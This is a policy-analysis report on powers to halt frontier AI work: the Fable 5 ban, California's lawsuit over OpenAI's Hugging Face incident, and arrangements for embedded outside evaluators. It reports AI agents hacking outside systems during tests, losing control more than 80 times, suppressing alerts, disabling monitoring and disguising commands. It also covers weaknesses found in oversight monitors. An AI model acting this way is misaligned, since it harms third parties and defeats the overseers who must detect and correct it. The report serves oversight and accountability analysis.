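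Stopping the model was disruptive because it was so widely deployed. Anthropic described the stop as the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* that more than 100 security experts demanded a reversal and that Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. The company's other models stayed available, which would have softened the effect on customers who could switch. The stop lasted less than three weeks.

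Anthropic did not object to the government having this power. Two days before the order, Amodei had argued that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing for serious risks (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The company objected that officials had not followed a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. A short written finding would have answered part of this complaint without slowing the order much, by stating which ability was dangerous, why other models did not pose the same risk and what Anthropic had to fix.

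### California's lawsuit

State officials have had to rely on requests and lawsuits. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they argued that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. They also told OpenAI to keep its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show that they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. By then, OpenAI had disabled ExploitGym. The letter warned of possible violations of state and federal law but did not itself compel the company to do anything.

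California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the company had stopped the tests. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an insecure environment and deceived the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported cases do not amount to 80 confirmed attacks. No court had ruled on the allegations as of the November reports on the suit.

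OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, which supports part of California's case. The report does not establish that the company deceived anyone, or that, as Bonta alleges, its culture put growth ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

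OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson also told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes this, alleging in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

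California wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and use secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks repayment of money and profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both defendants responsible for all of them, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could count far more violations, for example by including each misleading statement, but a court order would probably affect OpenAI's testing more than the penalties would.

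One of the state's arguments would let a judge weigh the tests' value against their danger. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California considers the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users greater than the social value of unsafe testing. If the court agreed, it could in effect give the state a power over internal tests that California's AI law does not provide. But a lawsuit takes months or years, and by then OpenAI may have replaced the models and the test environment.

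### How the cases compare

The table gives the costs of stopping, and its last column shows whether existing power was enough in each case or came late.

| Case | Who decided | Time taken | Known cost | Main difficulty | Was existing power enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | Non-profit board | Board reversed course within five days | Nearly all staff threatened to leave | Dependence on staff and investors | Only for a few days |
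| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Rollback began three days after launch | Probably small | Reach | Yes, but it came late |
| Hugging Face tests | On-call staff, then a company-wide response | About three weeks after the June alert | Probably small in June, large by late July | Number and capability | Yes, but it came late |
| September training run | Staff reviewing an alert | Allegedly two hours after detection | Unknown | Deciding after the alert | Yes, but allegedly late |
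| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, with the decision-maker unnamed | Before release | A late product | Capability | Yes |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's management | Before training | At least six weeks | Competition | Yes |
| Fable 5 order | Commerce Department | About a day after the order | Two models offline for everyone | Reach | Yes, under a law meant for exports |
| California's lawsuit | A court | Filed four months after the tests stopped | Undecided | Incomplete information | Undecided |

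Inside the companies, existing authority worked best when management wanted to stop. None of these cases shows a safety team, risk officer or committee blocking something that management still wanted to do. The OpenAI board came closest in 2023, when it removed the chief executive, but it could not make that decision last. Of the bodies covered here, only the Commerce Department stopped a model against its developer's wishes and kept it stopped for more than a few days.

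The late stops support different changes in authority. The testers of GPT-4o had already noticed something wrong, so the power to delay the launch might well have helped them. In June 2026, nobody who could stop ExploitGym thought they needed to, so a rule requiring a pause until staff understood the alert would have helped more than giving another committee a veto.

Growth in deployment directly affected some stops. With hundreds of millions of users, even a short interruption to Fable 5 was disruptive, and OpenAI's shutdown in July took longer because there were so many model versions. But a large customer base did not cause OpenAI's slow reaction in June, and a trigger based on user numbers would not have prevented it.

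### The cases nobody hears about

Public cases are a biased sample because outsiders are most likely to hear about failures that hurt someone and delays that a company wants to publicise. Suppose a safety team objects to 100 planned tests. Management cancels 60 and runs the other 40, four of which cause incidents. An outsider who sees only those four will think the team always loses, even though it won most of the time. If the company instead publicises five cancellations and the four incidents stay secret, the team will seem to always win.

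Companies sometimes reveal incidents only because somebody asks. Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its cyber abilities. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU. Successful restraint can be just as hard to check. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe. Outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic to learn why it waited and whether anyone inside objected to the delay.

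According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI described more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators, but the company had publicly reported only 27 by the time of the lawsuit. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, about two thirds of the incidents were not public. The private incidents could reveal more than the Hugging Face attack does about OpenAI's power to stop, because they may include cases in which staff noticed a problem early and ended the test before it harmed anyone.

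## What outside assessors inside the companies could see

An assessor who works inside an AI company can learn about incidents that the company never makes public. How far outsiders can rely on the resulting report depends on what the company let the assessor see and publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research study what its agents had done. Both organisations are non-profits that study AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August 2026. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back to resolve questions about how it had put the data together, and again to give them a more complete dataset.

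The researchers corrected at least one mistake because of the extra visits. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. A team that left after two days might have published the wrong account.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. If each researcher had read one transcript an hour for eight hours a day, together they would have finished 144 in six days, about 11%, so they left much of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior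 reasoning*, a commenter objected that the researchers had used a model for this that was responsible for some of the bad behaviour. If that model had been trying to hide something, it could have left it out of its summaries.

The records were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. Some of the agents' communication was also missing from the data.

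OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response and repair plans. The outside researchers concentrated on the last week of that period. They could therefore establish that the agents' actions were aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers, but not why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue after the June alert. The public account of that decision still comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the researchers' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but only OpenAI's covered the whole episode.

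OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The researchers state that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their assurance is more credible than the same one from OpenAI would be, because they knew what was missing and had less reason to hide it.

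METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models. But even an unpaid assessor has a reason to be lenient if it needs a developer's invitation. Wijk and colleagues say that while drafting their report, they were aware it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions but admit that this concern affected some of their judgement calls.

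In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their laptops on the premises. The company received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. METR's *Updates* reports that a similar three-week test at Anthropic in March also found several new weaknesses. These tests are good evidence that outsiders with internal access can find faults a company has missed.

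### The September promises

Outsiders had studied unreleased models before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In September, two of these companies promised broader and longer-lasting access.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, who should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI and said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Neither promise settled what an evaluator could see or what the company could remove from a report.

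Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed some answers in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter sets five conditions:

- Assessors should control what they write. No AI developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
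- Assessors should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the board. The company may remove only a few kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit.
- Assessors need protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unflattering conclusions.
- Assessors should have the same access as senior staff who assess similar risks, including private conversations with employees.

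The signatories include Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that AI needs extraordinary government intervention, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project. People who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is therefore support inspection. Several other signatories run or work for evaluation organisations and could gain from more demand for their services.

The negotiations were harder than the promises had suggested. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people who said both companies still wanted strict control over what assessors published as late as 5 October. The companies feared that assessors would carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was having employees watch the assessors work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights only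 for evaluators new to the company. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports and said it normally redacts confidential information.

Commercial secrets are hard to separate from safety evidence. Details of a change in how a company trains its models could be valuable to a competitor and could also explain why the models have become harder to monitor. Removing those details from a report makes the assessor's conclusion harder to check, as happened later when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of the company's pace.

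### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require it to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the information.

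METR has the highest of three levels of access. Assessors at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those at the middle level see more and don't need approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report at the lowest level, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The promise to give up editorial control therefore does not yet cover every outsider Anthropic works with.

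Even METR normally cannot see the architecture, or basic design, of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks because assessors may also work for other developers, though it tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. This limit matters because some designs could make a model's reasoning much harder to read. Anthropic also requires the six assessors to keep their work from other METR staff, which protects secrets but makes it harder for METR to compare developers.

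OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and expects to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work, will help monitor and debug training runs.

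| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight | A separate task for each |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Not reported |
| Systems seen | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and architecture | Selected models, code, training records and monitoring systems | What OpenAI agrees each task needs |
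| Freedom to speak to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Staff OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others | Pre-approved researchers for Transluce, unclear for the others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Confidential information |
| Right to publish | Yes, without approval | Two reports, after redaction | Yes, after redaction |
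| Payment | METR takes none, but developers give it free use of models | Not reported | None for METR, not reported for the others |
| Power to stop | None announced | None announced | None announced |

The terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limit what its researchers can see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it looks bad. Access covers only agreed models and periods. One claim Apollo will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If a model had tried once in the past year and Apollo had records for four randomly chosen months of that year, Apollo would have a two in three chance of missing the attempt.

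Apollo also cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week. If the logs for that week are outside the agreed period and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report that the monitor was off.

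The engineer might not be free to tell Apollo. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee contacts the assessors without OpenAI's approval, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a manager's decision would therefore lose the main advantage of talking to an outsider. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

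These restrictions are hard to reconcile with Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the organisations OpenAI chose and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but not the September promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed.

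OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. It also argues that it has given them deep access to some of its most sensitive models and tools. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company describes the agreements as a first phase. The agreements give outsiders access to training that no release test would cover, but Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to the forum's conditions on staff contact and redaction.

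Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* expects them to spend most of their time keeping up, and wants the team to grow as models become more capable. Six people would need almost ten weeks to check the 141,000 past evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, at one minute per run. A small team therefore depends on employees to tell it where to look, so employees' freedom to talk becomes more important as deployment grows.

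### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave only one reason, the way Korbak had communicated with METR. Balesni reports a similar complaint about talking too much to outside safety organisations.

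Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press and say they had followed the company's norms. They argue that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was still writing its rules on sharing information while Korbak worked with METR. Wang's case instead involved an executive's sensitive email, which Wang had opened (by accident, according to the letter) and reported within minutes.

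The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The researchers feared that without clear rules, their colleagues would have to guess what might get them dismissed.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to outside assessors. It signed the four agreements about five weeks later, so this work continued despite the researchers' fear that the dismissals might end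 it.

The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep personnel matters private, but this secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing its accusations with the researchers' account. The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear when the three acted, and dated copies of those rules would help resolve that dispute. A board committee could examine the copies and the investigation file, then publish a short finding without revealing private details.

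Other employees may become more cautious even if OpenAI was justified in firing the researchers. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company gave no more specific reasons. An employee who knows only that a colleague lost a job after working closely with METR may decide to say less to the next assessor. The list of approved staff in Apollo's agreement partly solves this problem because people on it know they may talk, but it doesn't help an employee who notices something wrong and isn't on the list.

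### Seeing and deciding

None of the announced terms gives an assessor power to delay or stop anything, and the forum's minimum conditions do not require it. Suppose METR's team discovers that a model in training at Anthropic has been disabling part of its monitoring. The team can warn the staff responsible that day and publish its finding later, but only Anthropic can pause the run. If management disagrees with the warning, publication may pressure it to reconsider, but perhaps only after the run has finished.

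Companies may still act on what assessors tell them. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards that METR and Redwood found over the summer, although the researchers had not verified this. Fixing software costs far less than cancelling a training run, so these fixes don't show how OpenAI would respond to an assessor who wanted a run stopped.

Letting assessors contact the board directly could make their warnings more effective without giving them a veto. At OpenAI, an assessor could take urgent findings to the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release that management has approved. The committee would hear about the danger from someone who does not report to the chief executive.

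The reports METR has published since October provide little evidence of how well the new arrangements work. METR published the results of the OpenAI monitoring test on 22 October, but the test had ended in August. Its study of Anthropic's pace of development followed on 5 November, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described the study as separate from the embedded programme in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, but it had done the same kind of review for earlier reports, before it had employee-level access.

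Apollo has not said when its four months begin. If they began on the day of the announcement, they would end in mid-March 2027. The usual gap between major releases is slightly shorter than four months, so OpenAI could release a model before Apollo finishes assessing it.
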